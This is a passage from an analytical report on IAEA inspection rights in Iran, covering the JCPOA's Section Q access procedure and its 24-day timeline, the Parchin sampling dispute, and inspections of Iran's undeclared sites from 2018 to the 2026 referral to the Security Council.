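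The formula from the previous section helps to show how close the decision was. Suppose that "very likely" means a probability of 90%. Suppose also that, because Israel had already destroyed the reactor, exposing the rest of the programme was worth only two mistaken demands, not 20. A demand was then justified if it had more than about a 6% chance of uncovering a violation, allowing for the possibility that Syria would refuse. If Syria had one chance in ten of agreeing, and a visit had an even chance of finding something, the overall chance was 5%, just too low. Any value in showing other states that the IAEA would use its powers could easily have been enough to justify a demand.

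This makes Heinonen's position reasonable, but mainly for its effect on other states. In Syria, as in Romania, the decisive change was a new government with no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. Assad's government kept its reactor fuel hidden for 13 years after the non-compliance finding, until the government fell.

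## The access procedure in the 2015 Iran agreement

North Korea and Syria could keep stalling inspectors because neither country's safeguards agreement set a deadline for opening a site. The negotiators of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) wanted to prevent Iran from doing the same. Under the agreement, concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union promised to lift sanctions. UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the full text. Section Q of the agreement's first annex (paragraphs 74 to 78) sets out the procedure for undeclared sites.

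American officials had raised hopes of stronger access rights. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, recall press reports from April 2015 that the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, expected "anywhere, anytime access". Three months later the secretary of state, John Kerry, said that arms control had no such standard, and other officials explained that only a military occupation could provide it. Iran had not lost a war, as Iraq had in 1991, and it accepted a deadline instead of access on demand.

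### From a concern to a written request

Paragraph 74 requires the IAEA to act in good faith, respect Iran's sovereign rights and ask for no more access than it needs. It also bars the IAEA from using a request to interfere with military or other national security activities. These rules limit the purpose of a request but do not restrict where inspectors may go, and *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a guide to the agreement, counts military facilities among the places covered. Alterman, in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, describes the procedure as denying inspectors all access to sites that Iran calls military, which the paragraph does not say.

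Under paragraph 75, the IAEA must give Iran "the basis" for its concern about an undeclared location and ask for clarification. The concern may be about undeclared nuclear material or activities, as with a special inspection, or about anything else that breaks the JCPOA. Iran had promised, for example, not to simulate nuclear explosions on a computer and to get permission before using certain high-speed cameras suited to developing a bomb. The IAEA could therefore ask about a workshop that had never held uranium.

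If Iran's explanation doesn't resolve the concern, paragraph 76 allows the IAEA to request access, but only to verify that nothing forbidden is going on at the location. The agency must give its reasons in writing and "make available relevant information".

Paragraph 77 allowed Iran to propose an alternative to access. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can do this only if it is unable to provide access, but the 2015 agreement did not set that condition. Iran's alternative had to let the IAEA verify the absence of forbidden activity at the location in question, so an affidavit from the site's manager would be very unlikely to suffice.

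None of these paragraphs sets a standard of proof. They refer throughout to "concerns", and the IAEA decides whether it still has any after hearing Iran's explanation. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Security Council set a firmer test, but for reporting rather than access. It asked the Director General to report to it whenever he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a problem directly affected Iran's commitments.

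Section Q requires the IAEA to explain its concern, and Iran must then give an answer that resolves it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* overstates this requirement when it says that the burden of proof is on the IAEA, which would have to produce the evidence it was hoping to find at the site. The criticism is stronger at the next stage, where the IAEA might have to persuade several governments.

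### Twenty-four days

Iran and the IAEA have 14 days from the written request to agree on a visit or an alternative. If they fail, the matter goes to the Joint Commission, made up of Iran and the seven other participants. The Commission must meet within three days of a member's request, and it has seven days in all. If Iran and the IAEA still can't agree, the Commission's members "would advise on the necessary means" to resolve the concern, by consensus or with five of the eight votes. Iran then has three days to carry out the advice.

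Hibbs and Persbo take the word "advise" to suggest that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do. But under the same paragraph Iran "would implement" the necessary means, so a refusal would give the other participants a strong complaint. A less noticed weakness is that the Commission doesn't have to recommend a visit, since five members could accept documents or an interview instead.

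Iran could extend the process beyond 24 days in two ways. First, as Alterman and *Inspections and Monitoring* both note, Iran had no deadline for answering the IAEA's initial questions, and the 24 days began only after that exchange. Alterman thinks the general duty of good faith would rule out a delay of years, but Iran could plausibly take some time to find the right experts and records. Second, paragraph 78 set no time limit on alternatives to a visit. If the IAEA accepted an alternative and it failed, the Commission's seven days began only then.

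### A fast refusal and a slow one

If Iran defied the Commission, any other participant could start the JCPOA's general dispute procedure, which ends at the Security Council. In both hypothetical cases below, the process begins on 1 March 2017, when the Commission still had eight members, and Iran refuses to open the site. In the fast case, Iran answers within days and nobody agrees to an extension. In the slow case, Iran takes three months to answer, the IAEA tries sampling a neighbouring building, and the Commission extends its review of the dispute by 30 days.

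| Stage | Time limit | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA gives the basis for its concern | None | 1 March | 1 March |
| Iran explains | None | 5 March | 30 May |
| IAEA requests access in writing | None | 6 March | 13 June |
| Iran and the IAEA finish negotiating | 14 days | 20 March, without agreement | 27 June, with agreement to sample next door |
| Alternative proves inconclusive | None | Not tried | 8 August |
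| Joint Commission advises a visit | 7 days | 27 March | 15 August |
| Iran's time to comply ends, and a participant complains | 3 days | 30 March | 18 August |
| Joint Commission fails to settle the complaint | 15 days, extendable by consensus | 14 April | 2 October |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days; ministers can extend by consensus | 29 April | 17 October |
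| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion, and the complainant notifies the Security Council | 5 days | 4 May | 22 October |
| UN sanctions return | 30 days | End of 3 June | End of 21 November |

Sanctions return 94 days after the IAEA's first question in the fast case and 265 days after it in the slow case. Iran can add 86 of the extra 171 days on its own by answering late. The other 85 are added only if the IAEA takes longer to study the answer and accepts Iran's proposed alternative to access, and if no other participant blocks an extension.

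The Bipartisan Policy Center put the actual delay at 54 days by adding 30 days of dispute procedure to the 24-day access process. By that reasoning the figure should be 59, because the Commission also gets five days to consider the advisory board's opinion. Sanctions would take another 30 days to return. The agreement does not guarantee inspectors access on any of these dates. After day 24 it provides only for penalties, and Iran can keep refusing access if it is willing to bear them.

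The penalty was unusually easy to trigger. After a complaint, the Security Council would vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions would return automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions with its veto, which it could normally use only to block them.

Alterman finds nothing in the JCPOA that requires a state to use the access procedure in Section Q before complaining that Iran has broken the agreement. A direct complaint could bring sanctions back in 65 days.

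The Bipartisan Policy Center feared that a penalty as heavy as the return of UN sanctions would discourage inspectors from following up weak leads, because nobody would want to wreck the agreement "over a shed". This is a good objection, but the Center goes too far in calling UN sanctions the only recourse. A dissatisfied participant could also suspend some of its commitments, for instance by restoring a few of its own sanctions. The penalty also threatened Iran less as trade grew, because the returning UN sanctions would not apply to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran.

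### Could Iran clean up in time?

The best-known criticism of Section Q was that 24 days gave Iran time to empty a building. President Obama replied that a nuclear facility was "not something you hide in a closet" and that nuclear material would leave a trace. Hibbs and Persbo agree that the IAEA could still detect the main signs of nuclear material after 24 days, provided it knew exactly where to look.

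Iran's own record supports them. *Inspections and Monitoring* cites the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge research site that outsiders publicly identified. Iran had more than six months to clean it before inspectors took samples in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. The chapter contrasts this with Lavisan-Shian, a site suspected of centrifuge and weapons research. Iran bulldozed it, planted a garden and built a playground before letting inspectors in, and they found no nuclear traces. But Arms Control Wonk (2012) adds that vacuum equipment once stored at Lavisan-Shian had uranium particles on it.

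Work that does not involve nuclear material is much easier to hide. Hibbs and Persbo accept that Iran could remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges and leave inspectors nothing to sample, though an intelligence service might notice the rush. Computer simulations of a bomb would be even easier to move. Section Q let inspectors ask about weapons research, but its timetable was better suited to finding uranium. A 24-day delay might therefore sharply raise the evidence needed to visit a detonator workshop while barely changing the evidence needed to visit an enrichment plant.

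People disagreed about how much that mattered. The Bipartisan Policy Center considered weapons research the most likely use of a secret site, because Iran had already mastered enrichment and had more to learn about building a bomb. *Inspections and Monitoring* treats producing nuclear material as the more fundamental constraint, since a bomb design is useless without it. That argument was stronger while the JCPOA kept enrichment to 3.67% than it would be if Iran already had a stock of uranium close to weapons grade.

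### Forty-three months at Parchin

The dispute over Parchin shows how long a state can delay access when it faces no deadline. In February 2012 the IAEA first asked to visit a building at this military complex that it suspected of housing an explosives chamber. Iran refused, although the Security Council had ordered it in 2010 to give the IAEA access without delay to all sites the agency requested. In September 2012 the Board called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", using the wording of paragraph 18. According to the IAEA, ten rounds of talks on its outstanding questions had produced no concrete results by May 2013. Inspectors obtained samples only in September 2015, 43 months after the first request.

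By then Iran had reworked the whole location, and satellite images had shown large amounts of liquid running out of the building. When the Director General, Yukiya Amano, went inside on 20 September, the chamber was not there. He saw a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

The IAEA had information that Iran installed the chamber at Parchin and then built the building around it. Removing it within 24 days would probably have meant opening the walls or roof while satellites were photographing the site. A delay of 43 months gave Iran time to present such work as renovation. Inspectors could establish that the chamber was gone, but not when it had been removed. Parchin is therefore good evidence that an open-ended delay can defeat an inspection of explosives work, but weaker evidence that a 24-day delay would.

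The visit to Parchin followed a separate "road-map", with a confidential arrangement for the site, that Iran and the IAEA signed on the day the JCPOA was concluded. It did not test Section Q, which had yet to take effect. When press reports in August suggested that Iran would be inspecting itself, Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, said that this misrepresented the plan. He called the arrangement "technically sound" but said he had a legal duty not to publish it. Some members of the US Congress talked of withholding money from the IAEA unless it published the arrangement.

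A month later, Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015) that Iranians had taken the swipe samples. He said that the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples' authenticity. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation told The Jordan Times that Iranian experts had done the work "in the absence of IAEA inspectors". The two statements are compatible if the IAEA watched from a distance. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* reports that the IAEA did so, and that Iranians took the samples under the inspectors' direction but without inspectors physically present.

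Juneau Empire's *UN agency* quotes Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of safeguards, as saying that the agency had let inspected states take samples more than 40 times before. He said video and still cameras recorded the work at Parchin. Diplomats said Iran had insisted on this compromise as a condition for any investigation there.

Cameras and a record of who handled each cloth can give good assurance that a sample came from the chosen spot and that nobody swapped it, but they are less able to replace an inspector's judgement about where to wipe. The Iranians took the samples before Amano entered the building, which the IAEA had previously seen only in satellite images. An inspector in the room might have noticed the odd floor and asked for a sample from a joint or crack.

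The IAEA drew no conclusion from the two uranium particles, but *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (Heinonen, 2016) cites a report that American officials thought the particles probably came from past weapons work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a Washington think tank opposed to the JCPOA, argued that the arrangement had failed to resolve the question and had also made it harder for inspectors to return. The second point is more serious because if a state can show that inspectors have already sampled a building, a request to sample it again looks like harassment, even if the first sampling was poor.

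### What Iran would learn from a request

Section Q requires the IAEA to give Iran the basis for its concern and "relevant" information, but not everything it knows. The Bipartisan Policy Center also warned that governments would stop sharing intelligence if the IAEA had to disclose everything. The IAEA can often explain its concern with a satellite image or a customs record instead of an agent's report. The Additional Protocol also requires it to give reasons for a visit, so the disclosure problem did not begin with the JCPOA.

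Some risk to intelligence sources remained, however. *Inspections and Monitoring* suggests that a request would most likely follow a tip from the CIA or another intelligence service, and notes that Western intelligence had found both the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants before Iran installed any centrifuges there. A government with such information might withhold it to protect a source, because it doubted that a visit would expose anything, or because it preferred to keep watching the site or to sabotage it.

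Waiting could reduce this drawback. The same chapter predicts that the IAEA and its informants would wait until a secret plant was too far advanced to conceal but not yet operating. At that stage, a satellite image might be enough to justify asking about the site, and Iran would find it hard to undo the construction in 24 days. Waiting makes sense for an enrichment plant, but much less for a small laboratory, which Iran could use and abandon before anyone asked about it.

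### Who could block a visit

Critics feared that the Joint Commission would turn a technical question into a diplomatic one. The voting rule guarded against the most obvious danger, that Iran, China and Russia would together block a decision. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, point out that the three could not do so without help from a Western member. France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had exactly the five votes needed for a decision.

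The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had only the five votes needed to require access, so the vote would fail if any of them abstained or stayed away. Alterman notes that a single country could not force a visit and might have to bargain with the others over unrelated matters. Some American critics expected European governments to be reluctant to vote for access once their companies had contracts in Iran.

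After the United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018, the four remaining Western members needed the support of China, Russia or Iran itself to reach the five votes required to compel a visit. A single country still could not veto a visit, but Iran, China and Russia could now block one together.

Governments could also apply political pressure before a vote, since only the IAEA could start the procedure. Alterman suggests that they might overcome an unwilling IAEA by helping to choose a sympathetic Director General or by threatening the agency's funding, more than a quarter of which came from the United States. But a request obtained by threatening the agency's budget would give Iran a fair reason to question the good faith that paragraph 74 requires.

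### A procedure that stayed on paper

As far as is publicly known, the IAEA never formally invoked Section Q. The Joint Commission's work was confidential, so outsiders cannot completely rule out a request that Iran satisfied privately. But when the IAEA met resistance over undeclared locations while the JCPOA was in force, it relied on Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA had good reasons to rely on the Additional Protocol instead of Section Q. The protocol already allowed visits at 24 hours' notice, and paragraph 74 left that right intact. Section Q set a deadline if Iran refused access, but using it meant sending the dispute to a political body and risking the whole agreement. After May 2018, the IAEA's supporters might also have lost the vote. Because the IAEA did not use Section Q, nobody knows whether Iran would have opened a site on the 24th day. The threat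 of Section Q may have encouraged Iran to accept some ordinary visits, but that is hard to show.

Section Q was supposed to last 15 years but lasted only about five in practice. Iran began exceeding the JCPOA's nuclear limits in 2019, after the United States restored its own sanctions. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's other extra inspection measures.

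### How the agreement ended

The United States made the first attempt to restore UN sanctions in August 2020. Most Security Council members answered that a country that had left the JCPOA could no longer use the agreement's procedures, and they ignored the American claim that the sanctions had returned.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the agreement, notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran on 28 August 2025. They had offered to postpone this step if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow another six months failed a week later. The six earlier resolutions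 on Iran came back into force at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

The JCPOA took effect on 18 October 2015, according to SIPRI, and Resolution 2231 was due to expire ten years later unless the old sanctions had already returned. The Europeans acted seven weeks before that deadline.

Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments, for example by keeping sanctions they should have lifted, and had not properly completed the dispute procedure. They therefore consider the notification void and say that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the Security Council's special role in Iran's nuclear programme. The Europeans reply that Iran had been in serious breach since 2019 and that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020.

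The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. Its procedure begins when a participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance, and the resolution does not require that state to have met its own commitments. The objection about the dispute procedure is stronger, because under the JCPOA the complaining state should describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure, and the process begun in 2020 had stalled years earlier. But the agreement does not specify who decides whether those efforts were sufficient, and most of the Council was satisfied with them.

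The automatic penalty avoided a veto in the Security Council, but winning the legal argument does not ensure that the sanctions work. Russia and China reject the result and can decline to enforce the sanctions, and China is the main buyer of Iran's oil.

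## Getting into Iran's undeclared locations, 2018 to 2026

While the JCPOA was still in force, the IAEA began asking Iran about four places missing from its declarations:

- Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran where it thought Iran kept material and equipment from its old nuclear programme
- Varamin, a suspected pilot plant for processing uranium
- Marivan, an outdoor site for testing explosives
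- Lavisan-Shian, the research site that Iran bulldozed in 2003 and 2004

Inspectors pursued these suspicions under Iran's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol. By the end of September 2020 they had taken samples at the first three places, and all three sets contained processed uranium. Iran has never explained the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin to the IAEA's satisfaction.

### The archive and the warehouse

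In 2018 Israel took documents about Iran's past weapons work from Tehran and shared them with the IAEA. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a warehouse at Turquzabad and pressed the IAEA to investigate it. Inspectors went there in February 2019.

The IAEA has not publicly discussed the archive. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2025), its officials say only that they review and verify anything a member state gives them. They had good reason to be careful, because the archive came from Israel, an enemy of Iran, and the argument over the alleged-studies documents had already lasted for years. In March 2019 an American official confirmed that the IAEA was still evaluating the archive.

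But the IAEA had begun looking at Turquzabad before that evaluation ended. Satellite images showed containers leaving the site and, as the IAEA (2021) reported, scraping and landscaping from early November 2018. In January 2019 the IAEA asked Iran whether it had stored nuclear material or equipment there, and Iran said it had not. In February the IAEA asked about the containers and requested access, and inspectors took samples the same month.

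Some critics think the IAEA has been too timid with the archive. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, point out that the agency holds the whole collection, which describes roughly 15 other major sites, but has never used it to produce a full assessment of Iran's weapons work. They also note that between 2015 and 2018 the agency paused its investigation of Iran's past.

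Inspectors still found uranium at Turquzabad when they visited five months after Netanyahu's speech, but the containers had gone, and the IAEA is still trying to learn what happened to them. If the agency had requested access sooner, inspectors might have found some of them. But Netanyahu had announced the location publicly, so Iran could have started moving them the day he spoke.

### Three letters

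The IAEA asked Iran about the other three places in separate letters in July and August 2019. It described them in two reports to the Board the following year. The first, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), gives the dates of the letters.

The letter of 5 July concerned a disc of natural uranium metal. The IAEA had indications that someone had drilled the disc and treated it with hydrogen in 2002 or 2003, and it wanted to know where the disc had come from and where it was now. The IAEA didn't name the place, Lavisan-Shian, until a meeting in May 2020. It didn't ask to return, because Iran had cleared and levelled the site so thoroughly that a visit would have had no value.

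On 9 August the IAEA asked about Varamin. It suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore there in 2003 and perhaps added fluorine, a step towards the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004.

In its letter of 21 August, the IAEA asked whether Iran had used or stored nuclear material at Marivan, where it might have tested explosives and shielding for neutron detectors in 2003. These detectors can show whether a test device has produced the burst of neutrons needed to start a chain reaction.

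The IAEA sent the information behind its questions as attachments to each letter and gave coordinates for Varamin and Marivan. It has not published the attachments, so outsiders can't judge how much of the information came from the archive. Iran maintains that practically all of it did.

The IAEA had seen work at Marivan from early July that looked like an attempt to clean up part of the site. This was several weeks before it asked Iran about Marivan and more than six months before it asked to visit. Albright and his co-authors believe that Iran hurriedly razed buildings there in response to an IAEA request for access, but the dates don't quite fit. Iran may have guessed or known that a request was coming, since the IAEA later found conclusive evidence, according to the same analysis, that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential records. Iran says scavengers knocked down an abandoned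 building for the scrap iron.

### The refusal

Iran answered none of the three letters, and the IAEA sent three reminders. On 26 January 2020 the agency gave notice of a visit to Varamin on 28 January, and on 27 January it gave notice of a visit to Marivan on 30 January.

The IAEA cited Article 5.c of the Additional Protocol, which covers environmental sampling at places a state has not declared, and Article 4.b.(i), which covers advance notice. By then it had waited more than five months for Iran to explain.

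On 27 January Iran replied orally that it was "unable" to provide access. In a letter the next day, it instead wrote that it would not "recognize any allegation on past activities" and was not obliged to respond to any. Iran based this position on the JCPOA and the Board's December 2015 resolution, which had closed the Board's consideration of Iran's past weapons work.

This argument was weak because the 2015 resolution ended only the Board's discussion of the possible military dimensions of Iran's programme. Iran still had to account for its nuclear material, including uranium it should have declared in 2003. The IAEA answered on 31 January that its requests were unrelated to the JCPOA. It added that Iran had offered none of the alternatives that Article 5.c requires if it really was unable to open the two places.

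The new Director General, Rafael Grossi, met the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in February, and his head of safeguards held talks in Tehran in April and May. On 21 May the IAEA sent Iran further information, some from open sources and some that Iran had provided in 2003. In its report of 5 June, also called *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), the IAEA quoted Iran as replying that it was now "willing to satisfy the Agency's requests" but saw "legal ambiguities" and was waiting for further clarification. Iran did not want its position on such a "non-urgent issue" described as a denial of access.

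By 2025 Iran had turned this into a complaint about evidence. In a note the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran claimed that "insufficient reasoning" had voided the legal basis for the two requests. It also denied that the IAEA had ever sent detailed information. Iran had a fair point about Lavisan-Shian, since it is hard to answer a question about an unnamed place. The complaint is harder to accept for Varamin and Marivan, where Iran had the coordinates and could at least have told the IAEA what the buildings were for. In January 2020 Iran had denied that it owed an answer, rather than asking for better reasons.

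### Why Iran gave way

On 19 June 2020 the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to satisfy the requests without further delay, "including by providing prompt access" to the two places (IAEA, 2020). Iran and the IAEA announced an agreement on 26 August, 68 days later, and inspectors then took samples at both.

The evidence had barely changed since January. The IAEA had supplied some extra information in May, but complained that Iran did not take it into account in its next letter. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) attributes Iran's change of mind to "international pressure". One source of pressure was the Board's resolution. Another came in August, when the United States tried to restore UN sanctions and most of the Security Council refused to go along. Iran was depending on those governments, which would have found it harder to take its side if it had kept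 refusing to open two sites. No public document shows how Iran's leaders weighed this, so the second explanation is an inference from the timing.

Iran's earlier consent at Turquzabad also suggests that politics mattered more than the strength of the evidence. The IAEA got access only about a month after its first question, while Iran was still keeping to the JCPOA's limits. A year later Iran was exceeding those limits in response to American sanctions, and it refused requests made under the same protocol.

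| Location | First question | Access requested | Access agreed | From question to agreement | From request to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | January 2019 | February 2019 | February 2019 | About a month | Less than a month |
| Varamin | 9 August 2019 | 26 January 2020 | 26 August 2020 | 383 days | 213 days |
| Marivan | 21 August 2019 | 27 January 2020 | 26 August 2020 | 371 days | 212 days |
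| Lavisan-Shian | 5 July 2019 | Not requested; inspectors had visited in June 2004 | – | – | – |

Published accounts disagree about which site inspectors visited first in 2020, but the inspectors had finished at both by 30 September. The wait for samples after the request for Varamin was therefore at most 248 days. That maximum is more than ten times the 24 days in Section Q of the JCPOA.

The agreement got inspectors into the sites without settling who was right about the law. Iran still describes the access as a voluntary gesture.

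### What the samples showed

At Turquzabad the IAEA found natural uranium particles whose composition suggested they came from conversion, the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment or other uses. It also found low-enriched particles containing uranium-236, and some slightly depleted ones. Iran said the site was a yard for storing detergents, food, textiles and tyres, where such a mixture would be unusual.

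Iran first suggested that a private company had stored equipment from a uranium mine at the site. That could explain ore dust, but not enriched uranium. In 2022 Iran suggested that a third party had contaminated the site deliberately, and it has relied on that explanation ever since. It also says that workers dismantled the missing containers at the site, whereas the IAEA believes the containers were removed intact. In November 2024 the IAEA still considered the particles unexplained.

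Iran said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA replied that this matched neither the satellite images nor the samples, and did not explain the uranium. Iran objects that not finding sodium sulphate after so many years doesn't prove that nobody made it there. That is true, but it doesn't explain where the uranium came from. The IAEA concluded that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant where Iran milled ore and turned it into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003. It thinks that Iran then moved equipment from Varamin to Turquzabad. Iran says that this claim rests on a single poor satellite image.

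The Marivan case ended differently, with the IAEA saying in May 2023 that it had no further questions. Iran had told the agency that another country ran a mine there until 1994 and that the bunkers were used to dispose of old munitions. It later added details about a chemical laboratory at the mine and blamed the foreign operator for the uranium. The IAEA accepted this as a "possible" explanation, but did not withdraw its assessment that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors.

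Inspectors went to Lavisan-Shian in June 2004, after outsiders had published satellite images of its demolition. Albright and his colleagues write that the clearance had made environmental sampling impossible. An Iranian *Explanatory Note* maintains that inspectors took soil and plant samples and found no contamination. Even if they did, the site's buildings and topsoil had already been removed, so a clean result was weak evidence that no nuclear work had taken place there.

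The IAEA instead looked for the uranium disc among the metal that Iran had declared at a Tehran laboratory. It couldn't determine whether the disc was there, because Iran might have melted it down and recast it. In May 2022 the agency concluded that Iran should have declared the work at Lavisan-Shian, and stopped asking about it.

By May 2022 Iran had given the IAEA no evidence of sabotage, and the "clues" it reported in 2025 came from its own security services. Israeli agents had removed an archive from Tehran, so they might also have been able to leave particles in a warehouse. But a saboteur would have needed a convincing mixture of materials, because the IAEA says some particles at Turquzabad have the same signature as material at the Tehran laboratory. Iran replies that it has never seen the data behind that comparison.

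The samples are the strongest evidence in the case because they could have contradicted the archive. If the documents had been invented, inspectors who followed them to Turquzabad and Varamin would most likely have found no processed uranium. They did find it, which supports the claim that Iran used or stored undeclared material at these places. The samples are much weaker evidence of what the material was for, and on that question the IAEA still relies more on documents and photographs from Israel.

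The delay did not spoil the samples at Varamin, where Iran had already had 16 years to clean up. It may have done more harm at Marivan, where inspectors could not enter the control bunker in 2020 and Iran later demolished it.

### From missing answers to non-compliance

*Iran U.N. Inspectors Find Radioactive Traces, Raising Fresh Concerns* (Norman, 2021) disclosed the results from the two sites. Days later, on 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol on the 23rd. The results were probably not the reason, because Iran stopped several of the JCPOA's other transparency measures on the same day. Inspectors have made no complementary access visits in Iran since.

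The IAEA could still ask questions under the safeguards agreement. In March 2022 it agreed with Iran on a process meant to finish the investigation by June, but Grossi reported that Iran's answers were not technically credible. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board censured Iran on 8 June by 30 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Iran responded by cutting back monitoring of its nuclear programme. The Board passed further resolutions in November 2022, June 2024 and November 2024.

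The last of these asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. As Albright and his co-authors summarise it, the IAEA now believed that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to one "undeclared structured nuclear programme" and that Iran had stored what remained of it at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It assessed that Iran had used uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make neutron sources for explosive tests. The metal came from about 10 kg that the Tehran laboratory had produced and never declared. The IAEA had earlier attributed the 19.8 kg gap at the same laboratory to measurement uncertainty. Iran says that there was never an imbalance and that the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003.

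The assessment also found "no credible indications" that an undeclared structured programme was still running. Iran quoted this back to the IAEA as proof that the whole dispute was about the distant past. But the IAEA doesn't know where the old material and equipment went, and uranium from 2003 is just as usable today.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* quotes the IAEA's central uncertainty, which was whether the undeclared material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

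### Did anyone demand a special inspection?

The IAEA probably never formally demanded a special inspection of Iran's undeclared locations. In 2020 it requested complementary access instead. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives a detailed account of the dispute and mentions no special inspection. Confidential letters could show otherwise, but a formal demand would have been only the second in the IAEA's history to an unwilling government, and the agency would have had little reason to leave it out.

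The Board repeatedly decided, in the language of paragraph 18, that action by Iran was "essential and urgent". It had used the same words about North Korea's two waste sites in 1993, but in Iran's case it attached them to a general demand for cooperation and answers.

Before February 2021 the IAEA did not need a special inspection, because the Additional Protocol gave it a quicker route that eventually worked. By then it had already sampled Varamin and Turquzabad. It next wanted the containers and their contents, but did not know where they were. The IAEA could have asked under paragraph 73(b) for records or for a return visit to Varamin. That might have shown other governments that the special inspection power could still be used, but it probably would not have found the missing material.

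### The war and the plant at Isfahan

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September set out how inspections could restart, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution.

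The bombing shifted the dispute from old traces to nuclear material that Iran had declared. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify how much survives or where it is.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never entered, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran told the IAEA about the plant shortly before the war, and the IAEA had to cancel its first visit when the bombing started. The plant is on Iran's list of declared facilities, so it is not legally an undeclared site, but the IAEA does not know precisely where it is. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, but did not say whether it contained uranium.

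This could happen partly because Iran stopped applying an IAEA rule in February 2021. The rule requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, but Iran denies that the rule is binding. Under the older version, a state normally had to report a plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, by which time the building could be nearly finished.

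### Are inspections impossible?

Iran argues that it can't be expected to implement safeguards as normal after being attacked. On 2 February 2026 it told the IAEA that ordinary safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, later insisted that his country had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with its July 2025 law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

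This argument has some merit at the bombed sites. The tunnels and halls may be dangerous, and the IAEA itself has twice stopped work because of military strikes. A report on where Iran's remaining uranium is stored would also be very useful to anyone planning another attack.

But the argument covers less than Iran claims. Grossi said on 2 March that, before the new attacks, Iran had continued to let inspectors into facilities unaffected by the 2025 bombing (IAEA, 2026). Iran reported several attacks on the site of the Bushehr nuclear power plant in March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there from 1 to 3 June with Iran's cooperation. The IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents at an office in Tehran, so nobody would have had to go near a damaged building. The attacks also can't explain Iran's earlier failure to account for the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad.

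Russia and China back Iran in the Board and can veto measures against it in the Security Council. Press accounts of the closed meeting in September 2026 report how they voted but not why, so it isn't clear whether they accept all of Iran's argument about impossibility.

### The referral and the November report

The 2025 resolution found Iran in non-compliance but did not send the case to the Security Council. The Board did so on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later, in a resolution proposed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 23 members voted in favour and eight abstained. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues.

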